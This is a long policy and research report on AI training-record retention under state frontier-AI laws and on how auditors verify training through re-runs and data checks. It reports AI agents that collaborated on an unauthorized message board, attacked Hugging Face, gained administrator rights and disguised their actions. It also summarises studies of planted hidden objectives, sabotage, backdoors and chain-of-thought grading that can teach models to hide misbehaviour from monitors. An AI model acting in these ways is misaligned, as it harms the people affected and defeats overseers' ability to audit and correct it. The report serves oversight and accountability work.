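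### Federal attempts to displace state laws

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Developers must comply with a state law until the task force persuades a court that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* likewise describes a tension between New York's separate standard and the administration's push for a single federal law. That tension has little effect on the five-year redaction rule, because all three states have the same rule.

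If Congress preempted the state requirements to publish frameworks and transparency reports, developers would stop making redactions under those laws and would have no new redacted information to retain. Whether they could discard the information they had already stored would depend on the wording of the federal statute, so a prudent company would keep it until a court ruled on the question.

The FRONTIER Act's proposed bar on new state obligations poses a more immediate problem for DIGIT. Unless the sponsors adopt the exception for more protective laws, a New York rule requiring developers to report how they trained a model could count as a new transparency obligation, even though the state law authorizing it dates from March 2026. A rule that only required developers to store records might escape the ban because it would require no disclosure, but section 1429 gives DIGIT the weakest authority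 for that kind of rule.

New York's law lets the office accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's incident reports, but this provision does not cover frameworks, transparency reports or redacted information. A developer that chose the federal route for incidents would still have to retain for five years any information it had redacted.

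## Experiments on re-running and verifying training from records

Even if a developer kept its training records, by choice or under some future rule, an investigator would still have to decide whether to believe them. The most direct check is to repeat some of the training and compare the result with what the developer saved. Researchers have tried this since 2021, mostly on small models. Their experiments suggest that an outsider can check a short stretch of training if the developer kept the right files, but nobody could realistically investigate a frontier model by repeating the whole run.

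### What a re-run needs

To repeat the thousand steps after step 40,000 in the earlier example, the auditor needs a starting checkpoint that contains more than the weights. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, usually also stores two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (the calculated directions of improvement) and one of their squares.

Suppose the running average of one weight's gradients is 1.0 and the new gradient is 0.2. An optimizer that keeps nine-tenths of the old average calculates 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. An auditor who has only the weights must start the average at zero and gets 0.02, or 0.2 after the usual correction for a fresh start. Either way, the optimizer moves the weight by the wrong amount.

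This memory can take up most of a checkpoint. Gensyn, a company that offers model training services, built a language model called Open-1B so that outsiders could check how it was made. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 1.6 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, and two running averages per weight, each stored in four. A full checkpoint therefore takes about 16 gigabytes, and the weights account for about 3 of them. If a developer saves space by keeping only the weights, an investigator can still test how the model behaved at that point but cannot re-run training exactly from there.

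The auditor also needs the training examples in the order the run used them. A list of datasets and the random seed (the starting number for the generator that shuffles the data) don't give this order, because ordinary data-loading software shuffles differently when the number of processors changes. Using the developer's seed on 8 processors instead of 48 would produce different batches. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this by fixing a single order for all the data, which depends only on the seed and the list of files, and then dividing it among the processors. The generator also matters, because the same seed produces different numbers on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) and an Apple GPU.

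The code and configuration must cover everything that changed during the run. Open-1B's training used three batch sizes, skipped ten steps after two sudden jumps in the gradients, and ran in seven segments because of engineering problems. Its code set the rules for batch sizes and skipped steps, but if an engineer makes such a change by hand, an auditor can repeat it only if someone saved the new configuration or wrote a dated note.

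### Why the same recipe gives different weights

An auditor with all these files may still get different weights. Training uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000 and rounds the result to 1,000. If it adds another 0.4, it gets 1,000 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001.

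Real floating-point formats keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh added 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.16 in 32-bit arithmetic and rounded the total to 16 bits. One order of addition gave 23.390625 and another gave 23.375.

The order in which a GPU adds up a long sum depends on its design. Software settings can make one type of GPU use the same order every time, but they do not make different types use the same order. Srivastava and colleagues found that repeated training on one type of GPU gave identical models, while the same training on three types gave three different models.

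These differences grow because each step starts from the weights the last step produced. Slightly different weights give slightly different gradients, which push the weights further apart. If a difference started at one part in ten million of a weight's value and grew by 0.1 percent with each step, it would be as large as the weight itself after about 16,000 steps. Real differences do not grow this steadily, but a long run gives them many steps to build up.

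### Proof-of-learning and checks on training data

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured this drift while designing a way for a company to prove that it had trained a model, for example after a theft. Their method requires the developer to log four things:

- the weights at regular intervals;
- which examples each step used;
- a hash of those examples (a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data changes);
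- the training settings.

A verifier loads one logged checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next checkpoint, and accepts the log if the resulting weights are close enough to the logged ones. To save compute, the verifier repeats only the intervals in which the weights changed most, because honest training usually changes them gradually.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. They measured error on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained separately from different starting weights. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run gave about 0.97, so the copy was nearly as far from the original as an unrelated model, even though it had the same starting weights and data order. The training software's deterministic setting cut the error to 0.58 but slowed training and made the model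 less accurate. On a larger network, that setting did not help.

A verifier has to re-run training in short stretches because the comparison fails over a whole run. The developer must therefore have kept checkpoints at both ends of each stretch. Saving a checkpoint once per pass through the data, every 390 steps, kept the error well below 1. If the developer keeps only the final checkpoint, the verifier can repeat only the whole run.

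A developer can publish the hashes during training and show the examples only for the stretches a verifier asks about, which keeps the rest of its data private. A substituted example would no longer match its hash. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes of every step in a long run would fit on a laptop. But nobody can recover a deleted file from its hash. If a model began as a copy of an earlier model, the method also requires a log for the earlier one.

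Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, addressed a question closer to a regulator's, namely which data a developer used. The developer gives the verifier its data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier then uses the fact that a model briefly predicts the examples it has just seen better than other text. For each example, the verifier calculates:

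memorization = average loss on text the model has not seen − loss on the example

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. A paragraph's memorization score is the model's average loss on unseen text minus its loss on that paragraph, so losses of 3.0 and 2.8 give a score of 0.2. The score tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the paragraph and then fade. If the developer's log puts the paragraph in the wrong stretch of training, or the run never used it, the score won't peak where expected.

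The main test used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which the researchers trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. By sampling 1 percent of the data, they could detect when a developer had claimed to train on data it did not use, even if that data was a small share of the total. They put the computation needed for the new checks at 1.3 percent of that used for the original training.

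Undeclared data was harder to find because a verifier cannot score examples it does not know about. When the researchers secretly added computer code equal to 5 percent of one stretch of training, the memorization test missed it. However, the weights changed by an unusual amount in that stretch, and re-running it exposed the addition. Both checks could still miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches. This gap is serious for safety investigations because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few examples are enough to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

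*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sketched how inspectors could apply such checks to large developers. A developer would first submit only hashes of its training records. Inspectors would later check that the records accounted for the weight snapshots logged on the developer's chips. They would do this on a computing cluster that both sides trusted, so that nobody had to see the raw data.

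Developers can forge training logs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed proof-of-learning that works at scale and resists forgery as an unsolved problem.

### Making a re-run match exactly

Verification methods that accept approximate matches need a tolerance, and a dishonest developer can hide changes within it. If honest re-runs always matched bit for bit, any mismatch would be evidence of an error or a false record. But *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that a correct re-run on different hardware may not match exactly.

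Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the hardware differences by having the developer train in 64-bit arithmetic and round each intermediate result to 32 bits, which removes most of the small discrepancies. Sometimes two GPUs still produce values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and one rounds up while the other rounds down. The developer therefore logs its rounding direction whenever a value falls near a boundary, and the auditor uses the log to round the same way.

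This worked for every pairing of three Nvidia GPU types, for an image model trained from scratch and for a 117-million-weight GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step.

The size of the rounding log is the main obstacle for large models. The log took about 20 megabytes for each GPT-2 step of 512 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). If it grew in proportion to the tokens, a small model trained on 400 billion tokens would need about 16 petabytes of rounding records, far more than its checkpoints. An auditor would need only a few of these entries, but the developer cannot predict which ones.

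The alternative is to make every machine add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a software library called RepOps. When multiplying matrices, RepOps lets a GPU calculate different entries of the result in parallel but adds the terms within each entry in a fixed order. With RepOps, training a language model with about a billion weights took 67 percent longer on a data-center GPU and 374 percent longer on an older GPU with less memory. No rounding log is necessary, but the developer must use the library from the first step, so an investigator cannot apply it to a finished run.

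In principle, a developer could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it performed each calculation correctly, which a verifier could check without repeating any training. Arun and colleagues estimate that such proofs require at least 10,000 times as much computing as the work they cover. Srivastava and colleagues report that, for one small image model, a published proof method took 22 minutes per training step, while their own re-run method took 6 seconds.

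### Settling a dispute over one step

Exact matching makes it possible to settle a disagreement without repeating much of the training. In Arun and colleagues' scheme, two companies perform the same training run and report different final models. A referee with little computing power has to decide which is wrong.

Suppose the run has a million steps. Each company sends the referee hashes of 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps. The companies repeat those steps and save 100 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 100 steps. One more round identifies a single step, and by then each company has repeated about 1 percent of the run. The companies then compare hashes of the individual calculations within that step, and the referee repeats only the first one that differs. For a model with 8 billion weights, the 100 initial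 checkpoints take up a few terabytes. Saving 20 instead reduces the storage to a few hundred gigabytes, but the companies must then repeat between 5 and 6 percent of the run.

The referee reaches the right answer as long as at least one of the companies is honest. An attorney general investigating a frontier developer would have no second company's results to compare, because nobody else would have performed the same run. The hashes would still help if the developer had deposited them during training, because it could not later change its account of a checkpoint, and the investigator could choose any interval between two surviving checkpoints and ask for a re-run.

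### What outsiders have done with open training runs

A few organizations publish their training records, so outsiders can test how useful they are. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of language models, with their intermediate checkpoints and the exact order of their training data. Choi and colleagues used both to repeat their memorization test on models they had not trained. They examined versions with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, using 10 percent of the data and only the checkpoints near each stretch of data tested. The peaks in memorization appeared where the published data order predicted, and were clearer in the larger models. Outsiders could therefore confirm part of a developer's data log without re-running any training.

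Recent open releases such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3, the Swiss-led Apertus and the community project Marin also publish weights, data and training recipes. Donaghy and colleagues say that someone with enough computing power could follow such a recipe and train a similar model, but not an identical one, because of the rounding differences. Reproducing test results is easier. When they ran standard tests on a downloaded checkpoint of OLMo 2, the previous generation, they got exactly the published score of 26.9 percent on a widely used multiple-choice exam.

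Following another team's recipe was less straightforward. The Open-1B team adapted the OLMo 2 recipe, including its advice on keeping training stable, but the gradients began to grow steadily after about 116 billion tokens. The team traced this to a fault in its own low-precision software and changed both the software and the model's design. An investigator who repeats a developer's recipe with different software might have similar problems and mistake them for evidence that the recipe was false.

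Open-1B is the most complete test so far of whether outsiders can check a language model's training from records. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens over about a month, using 48 GPUs and a newer version of RepOps that works across many GPUs. It published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps, a hash for every step, and a tool that replays steps on other people's computers. The roughly 810 checkpoints take up about 13 terabytes, by the arithmetic above.

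At the speeds the team reports, one high-end GPU would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and more than two years to replay all 80,957. The team instead proposes that many volunteers each check a few steps. To check a step between two checkpoints, a volunteer has to start from the earlier checkpoint and work forward.

The team reports one check of its own, made when it restarted training after a failure. It repeated some steps and used the hashes to compare them with the first attempt. This is useful evidence that the records are sufficient, but it is weaker than an outside audit because the same people ran both attempts with the same software. Gensyn also makes RepOps, so an auditor who uses it relies partly on the developer under audit.

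The team also trained the same design on the same data in the same order using standard software and ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, whereas Open-1B used 8-bit arithmetic for most of its calculations. By the end, the two models' losses differed by about 0.2, meaning one typically gave the correct next token a probability roughly 20 percent higher than the other did. A full re-run from perfect data records can therefore produce a noticeably different model if the number format changes, so the recorded configuration must include that format.

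Exactly reproducible training was about five times slower than training with optimized standard software, compared with 67 percent slower in the earlier RepOps tests. This is probably in part because the earlier tests used slower 32-bit arithmetic for both versions, while the standard software in the newer comparison could use faster 16-bit arithmetic. Partly because of the slowdown, the team trained Open-1B on a tenth of the data used for the similarly sized OLMo 2 model, and Open-1B scored lower on most tests.

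### How far this carries to frontier models

Based on the reported speeds, training Open-1B took about 4.5 × 10^21 operations. The statutory threshold for a frontier model is about 22,000 times higher. No experiment described here comes close to that scale, and the costs may not grow in proportion.

A fivefold slowdown would be very hard to impose on frontier developers, since it might raise the computing cost of a $100 million run to about $500 million. Smaller slowdowns may be possible. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that rewriting the matrix software used to run models so that it always adds numbers in the same order reduced its speed by about 20 percent. It also reports that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end.

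This would be important evidence that a frontier developer can feasibly remove much of the randomness in training. But a deterministic system only guarantees the same result on the same kind of machine, so an auditor might need access to DeepSeek's hardware and software to get a match.

Approximate checks of short stretches of training seem more practical. Repeating a thousandth of a run at the threshold takes 10^23 operations. The 30,000-processor cluster in the earlier example could do this in under an hour, while an auditor with 48 such processors would need 24 days. It therefore makes the most sense to do the re-run on the developer's own cluster, with the auditor choosing the stretch and supervising the work.

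The storage for such checks would be affordable. If a developer kept 20 pairs of checkpoints, each marking the start and end of a short stretch of training, storing all 40 would cost $4,000 a month at the 10 terabytes per checkpoint and $10 per terabyte a month assumed earlier. The developer should not choose the stretches itself, because it could then behave well only during those. An outsider could choose them at random during the run, or the developer could keep more pairs than the auditor would eventually check.

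Some audits would still need specialist equipment, because a trillion-weight model does not fit in the memory of an ordinary computer. Volunteers could not replay its training steps as they can with Open-1B. Checking individual calculations, as Arun and colleagues propose, would reduce the memory needed, but their version covers only training on a single GPU.

### Reinforcement learning

All of these experiments used training data that existed before the step that used it. In reinforcement learning, the data consists of the model's own attempts. Choi and colleagues state that their method does not apply to reinforcement learning because the developer cannot fix in advance the order of data that does not yet exist.

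Rounding also does more damage at this stage. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and picking one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose it picks "yes" if a random number is below the probability of "yes" and "no" otherwise. If the random number is 0.50000, a machine that calculates 0.50001 writes "yes" and one that calculates 0.49999 writes "no". The rest of the attempt may then differ completely, along with its score and the training that follows. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites measurements on a model with 7 billion weights in which batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU generation changed accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

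Developers also often use one program to generate attempts and another to train on them. The training calculation divides each token's probability under the current model by its probability when the model wrote it. If the generating program calculates 0.50 and the training program calculates 0.49 from the same weights, the ratio is 0.98 instead of 1, and training proceeds as if the model had already changed. An auditor would need to know which programs the developer used and the probabilities each one recorded.

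An auditor doesn't need to generate the attempts again if the developer saved them. With the text of each attempt, its score and the recorded probabilities, the auditor can repeat the weight updates as in pretraining. The developer would also need to save the results of any tools or websites the model used, since these may have changed, and the version of any model that awarded scores. Records of a trillion tokens, at four bytes for each token and four for its probability, take 8 terabytes, less than one full checkpoint of a trillion-weight model.

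Repeating the updates would not prove that the model wrote the saved attempts. An auditor could test this by loading the checkpoint and calculating how likely it was to produce them, although none of the experiments described here did so. Someone would also have to examine the scoring program or reward definition, because repeating the updates does not check the scores.

### Records needed for each level of reconstruction

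| Level | Records needed | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions taken | Dated decision notes, successive versions of the configuration, and the test results available at the time | Re-running cannot recover the reasons for a decision, so nothing replaces these notes |
| Data and stages used | Full data log in order, with hashes; dates and starting checkpoint of each stage; fine-tuning examples; reward definitions and saved attempts from reinforcement learning | With some checkpoints from during training, an outsider can test the log cheaply, but may miss small amounts of undeclared data |
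| Re-run of one stretch | Checkpoints at both ends, with the optimizer's memory in at least the first; data in exact order; code and library versions; configuration and number format; seeds and type of generator; hardware details; for reinforcement learning, saved attempts, scores, probabilities and tool results | Approximate matches worked on small models; exact matches across hardware needed special software or rounding logs from the start |
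| Re-run of the whole | All the records for one stretch, for every stage, plus the starting weights or their seed and a log of every restart, skipped step and manual change | Ordinary re-runs drifted far from the original; exact reproducibility made Open-1B about five times slower to train |

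## What auditors and incident investigators could find with training records

Re-running part of a model's training can show that a developer's records are genuine, but not whether they would help explain the model's behavior. Evidence on that question comes from controlled trials and case reports. In a trial, researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model and ask others to find it, so everyone can check the answer afterwards. In a case report, a developer or an outsider explains a fault that nobody planted, and readers usually have to trust much of the explanation.

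### Trials in which auditors could search the training data

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known trial, in which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. They first trained it on invented research documents describing dozens of supposed quirks in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit the quirks and to avoid admitting that it did so.

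Four teams who knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective. They combined searches of the data with interpretability tools, which inspect a model's internal calculations, and with prompts meant to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

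This trial probably overstates the value of training data. The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The data also described the flaw in plain English, and a developer whose model goes wrong by accident will rarely have thousands of documents explaining the fault.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes the same game played by AI agents instead of human teams. The agent could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning as well as by exact words. A single agent solved the game in 13 percent of attempts and often failed because it stuck to an early theory. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Researchers can restart an agent from the same position repeatedly to measure what each tool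 adds, which is impossible with human teams that already know the answer. Anthropic found that the data search and the interpretability tools were both key to winning. But it had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be inflated.

### How far auditors get without the data

In other trials, auditors had no training data, and some still succeeded. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, across 56 versions of one open model and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was correct.

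The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58 percent with the best of the 13 tool set-ups. In that set-up, a helper model wrote many opening passages, and the target model continued them as plain text, outside its usual chat format. Tools that read the model's internal calculations helped less, and one meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 percent.

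The results depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. They trained half the models on fictional documents describing it and the other half on conversations demonstrating it. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on the first group. The tool helped much less on the second group, and its advantage largely disappeared for models with the stronger training against confession. A likely reason is that a model trained on documents about its own flaw can be prompted to write more of them. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work that used simple interpretability methods to recover the fine-tuning data of some document-trained models.

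Auditors can therefore sometimes use the finished weights in place of a deleted dataset, but mainly when the data described the flaw. Accidental faults are more likely to come from examples and rewards, where these tools did worst and where surviving records would presumably matter most. *AuditBench* can't confirm that last point, because none of its set-ups included a search of the training data. Such a search would have been too easy on these models anyway, because half of the 6,000 conversations used to plant each behavior demonstrated it. An auditor who read ten at random would have had a better than 99.9 percent chance of seeing an example.

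Training data would have added little to an easier test that Anthropic ran in January 2026. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting files, and mixed them with two models without that training. An automated agent tested all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real pre-release audits, had two hours to pick out the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly from the transcripts, scores and summary reports.

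On its own, the automated agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because it averaged scores across thousands of transcripts and only a few were damning. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a model that could recognize a test and behave well during it would be harder to catch.

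A newer method also needs no training records. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers exposed hidden behaviors by training a limited set of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers. They did not need to know what triggered a behavior or use examples that closely resembled it. The method has worked in controlled settings, but the researchers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods. An auditor would have to train a copy of the model further, so the method would not work if the developer had deleted the weights.

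All these trials are small or artificial. They involve one hidden objective, 14 behaviors and three saboteurs, and Anthropic researchers took part in most of them. The auditors also knew there might be something to find. Most importantly, in the trials without training data, the auditors only had to find out what the model did. After an incident, an investigator usually knows that already and wants to know why.

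### Faults that developers traced to training

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

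OpenAI based this account on its knowledge of the reward signals and other changes, its test results, a trial with a small number of users and comments from its expert testers. Some testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but staff released it because the tests and the user trial looked good. The account is a fairly complete reconstruction of the decision to release the model, and it includes details unflattering to the company.

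OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less certain. The company called it an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". A direct test would be to repeat the update without the thumbs-up signal and see whether the flattery disappeared, but OpenAI did not report doing this. An outsider with the separate changes, their reward weights and the starting checkpoint could run that experiment. The retrained model would not need to match the original model's weights exactly, because the experiment tests whether the behavior changes.

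Only OpenAI held these records, and no state frontier law was in force at the time. The current laws would not have required OpenAI to keep them. The duty to keep test records, which California and New York dropped, would have preserved little of use, because it covered tests for severe harm and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The testers' comments were the best warning, but no version of these laws would have covered them unless a tester had raised them as a formal safety concern.

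A more trivial fault produced a much better trail of evidence. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff found the cause:

- They counted the words in ChatGPT's answers. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so by those figures a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other response.
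- They compared the model's attempts at the same reinforcement learning task, with and without the words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality favored the versions with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked.
- They tracked the words over the course of training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, which suggested that the habit had spread.
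- They searched the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 and found many with goblins and gremlins. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples, so one model's habit can pass to the next.

Without the scored attempts, OpenAI would still have known that the habit was concentrated in one personality, but it would have had much weaker evidence that a reward had encouraged it. Staff first saw the pattern in November 2025 and found the cause a few months later, after GPT-5.5 had started training. A developer that deleted its transcripts within weeks of each run might have had nothing left to compare. No state law required OpenAI to keep the transcripts, reward scores or fine-tuning examples.

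### Training errors found by checking old runs

The disclosures most relevant to safety concern an error that both OpenAI and Anthropic made. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehavior. If training also rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave out signs of misbehavior, so OpenAI had a policy against scoring the chain of thought during training.

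In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it had accidentally broken this policy. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system had found that scoring programs graded the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI built the system to detect such errors and used it to scan earlier runs, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that read a draft of OpenAI's paper at the company's invitation.

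The error affected 1.5 percent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models through their reasoning. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on that model's monitoring score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed but described a case these checks could miss. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, or about 15 in every million attempts overall, and the scoring program had marked down only those. The model could have learned to stop mentioning such goals without any change in its monitoring score. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

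Someone with the stored attempts could search them for such mentions and compare the scores with the scores the same program gave when it could not see the reasoning. Redwood's reviewer had only the post and the staff's answers. He considered the evidence reasonable if readers trusted OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" if they assumed the company had reported selectively.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts Anthropic's disclosures that it exposed models' reasoning to the reward function more than once. One error affected about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error affected fewer than one in 10,000 episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

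Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward function received would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98 percent chance of containing at least one. For the smaller error the chance is below 1 percent, and an auditor would need about 30,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of catching an error that affected one in 10,000. A developer that kept only a small sample of its transcripts would preserve evidence of widespread errors but probably not of rare ones. The records would also need to include exactly what the reward function received, because the attempt and its score alone would not reveal this kind of error.

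Only the two companies held the records needed to find these errors, and no state law required them to keep those records. The laws could apply indirectly if a large developer promised in its frontier AI framework not to score its models' reasoning. OpenAI withheld the amount of reinforcement learning involved as commercially sensitive, and Redwood's reviewer wrote that this was the most important missing fact. The five-year redaction rule would not help with anything OpenAI left out of its research post, because the statutes do not require such a post.

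### A fault traced with public records

Outsiders can go further when a developer publishes its records. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that distracting material in a prompt could make the open model OLMo 2 comply with harmful requests, a fault nobody had planted. The researchers used the model's internal activity to trace the behavior to particular examples in its preference data, which consists of pairs of answers labeled to show which is better.

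They then tested the explanation by changing the data. Removing the suspect examples reduced the harmful behavior by 63 percent, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78 percent. Removing everything contributed by certain models that had generated the answers reduced it by 85 percent. This is stronger evidence of a cause than OpenAI gave for the sycophantic update, because the researchers changed the data and measured the effect. A person still has to decide which of the behaviors the method finds are worrying. The researchers say they cannot extend these tests beyond OLMo until other developers release the same kinds of data and checkpoints.

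| Case | Records that mattered most | Who held them | Strength of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | Reward changes, test results, testers' comments | OpenAI | Good on the decision to release, tentative on the cause |
| Creature words | Scored attempts, fine-tuning examples, counts over training | OpenAI | Strong, but outsiders cannot check the data |
| Graded reasoning at OpenAI | Records of past reinforcement learning runs | OpenAI | Strong that the error occurred, weaker on its effects |
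| Graded reasoning at Anthropic | Records of what the reward function received | Anthropic | The same |
| Harmful compliance in OLMo 2 | Preference data and its sources, checkpoints | Public | Strong, with a measured effect from changing the data |

Apart from the OLMo 2 study, developers wrote these accounts about their own products and chose which to publish. Companies that searched their records and found nothing conclusive had little reason to report it, so the published cases can't show how often such searches succeed. They do show that developers themselves rely on training records when they need an explanation. Some findings embarrassed the companies, which makes it less likely that the companies made them up.

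### What investigators received after the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave outsiders unusual access to a developer's records, but those records covered what the agents did and not how OpenAI had trained them. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They describe their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them two main sets of data:

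- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning;
- 1.2 million entries from the unauthorized message board through which the agents communicated, containing more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators could ask for more data but could not retrieve any themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

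From these records, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used the board, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's scoring worked. The investigators also checked whether the records were complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they noted gaps, it supplied 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked among the transcripts for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity, though many transcripts had small gaps. An auditor could check training records similarly, for example by picking random examples from a data log and looking for them in the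 stored data.

The agents had also falsified evidence by disguising actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. They apparently did this only as small experiments. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the copy in any important way but cannot rule it out. Training logs could face the same risk wherever AI agents work on a developer's systems, which strengthens the case for depositing hashes of the logs elsewhere.

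The agreement between METR and OpenAI did not cover how the behavior arose during training. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to cooperate in some situations, which might explain why they followed strangers' requests. Agents had also been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. Testing the researcher's idea would require materials the investigators did not receive: the cooperation tasks and their reward definitions, transcripts from the training runs since May, and checkpoints from before and after the behavior appeared.

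METR has called for investigations into whether misbehavior comes from specific reinforcement learning runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, according to *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* in The Decoder, a technology news site. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The developer would have to preserve its training files for that long, and no state frontier AI law requires it to.

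OpenAI gave the investigators access voluntarily and could remove non-public information from their report. It removed some context on how it had trained and used the main model. The five-year redaction rule doesn't cover these removals.

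## What the statutory records would show about one model's training

Suppose a large frontier developer trains a model from January to May 2027, releases it in California, New York and Illinois on 1 July 2027 and withdraws it on 30 June 2030. In March 2033, security researchers discover that the model put the same subtle weakness into much of the payment software it wrote for customers, some of which is still running. Investigators want to know whether the developer's training examples taught the model to do this, whether a badly designed reward encouraged it, and who could have noticed. To show the minimum that the laws guarantee, assume that the developer obeyed every law and deleted each file on the first day it lawfully could. A real developer would probably keep more.

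### What would survive until March 2033

When the developer releases the model, it publishes a transparency report and blacks out one passage, which describes the software flaws the model was best at exploiting. California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois Act all require the developer to keep that passage for five years. The Illinois Act applies because it takes effect on 1 January 2027, under section 99 of the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. If the five years run from publication, the developer may destroy the passage in July 2032, eight months before the discovery. If they run from withdrawal, the developer must keep it until 30 June 2035.

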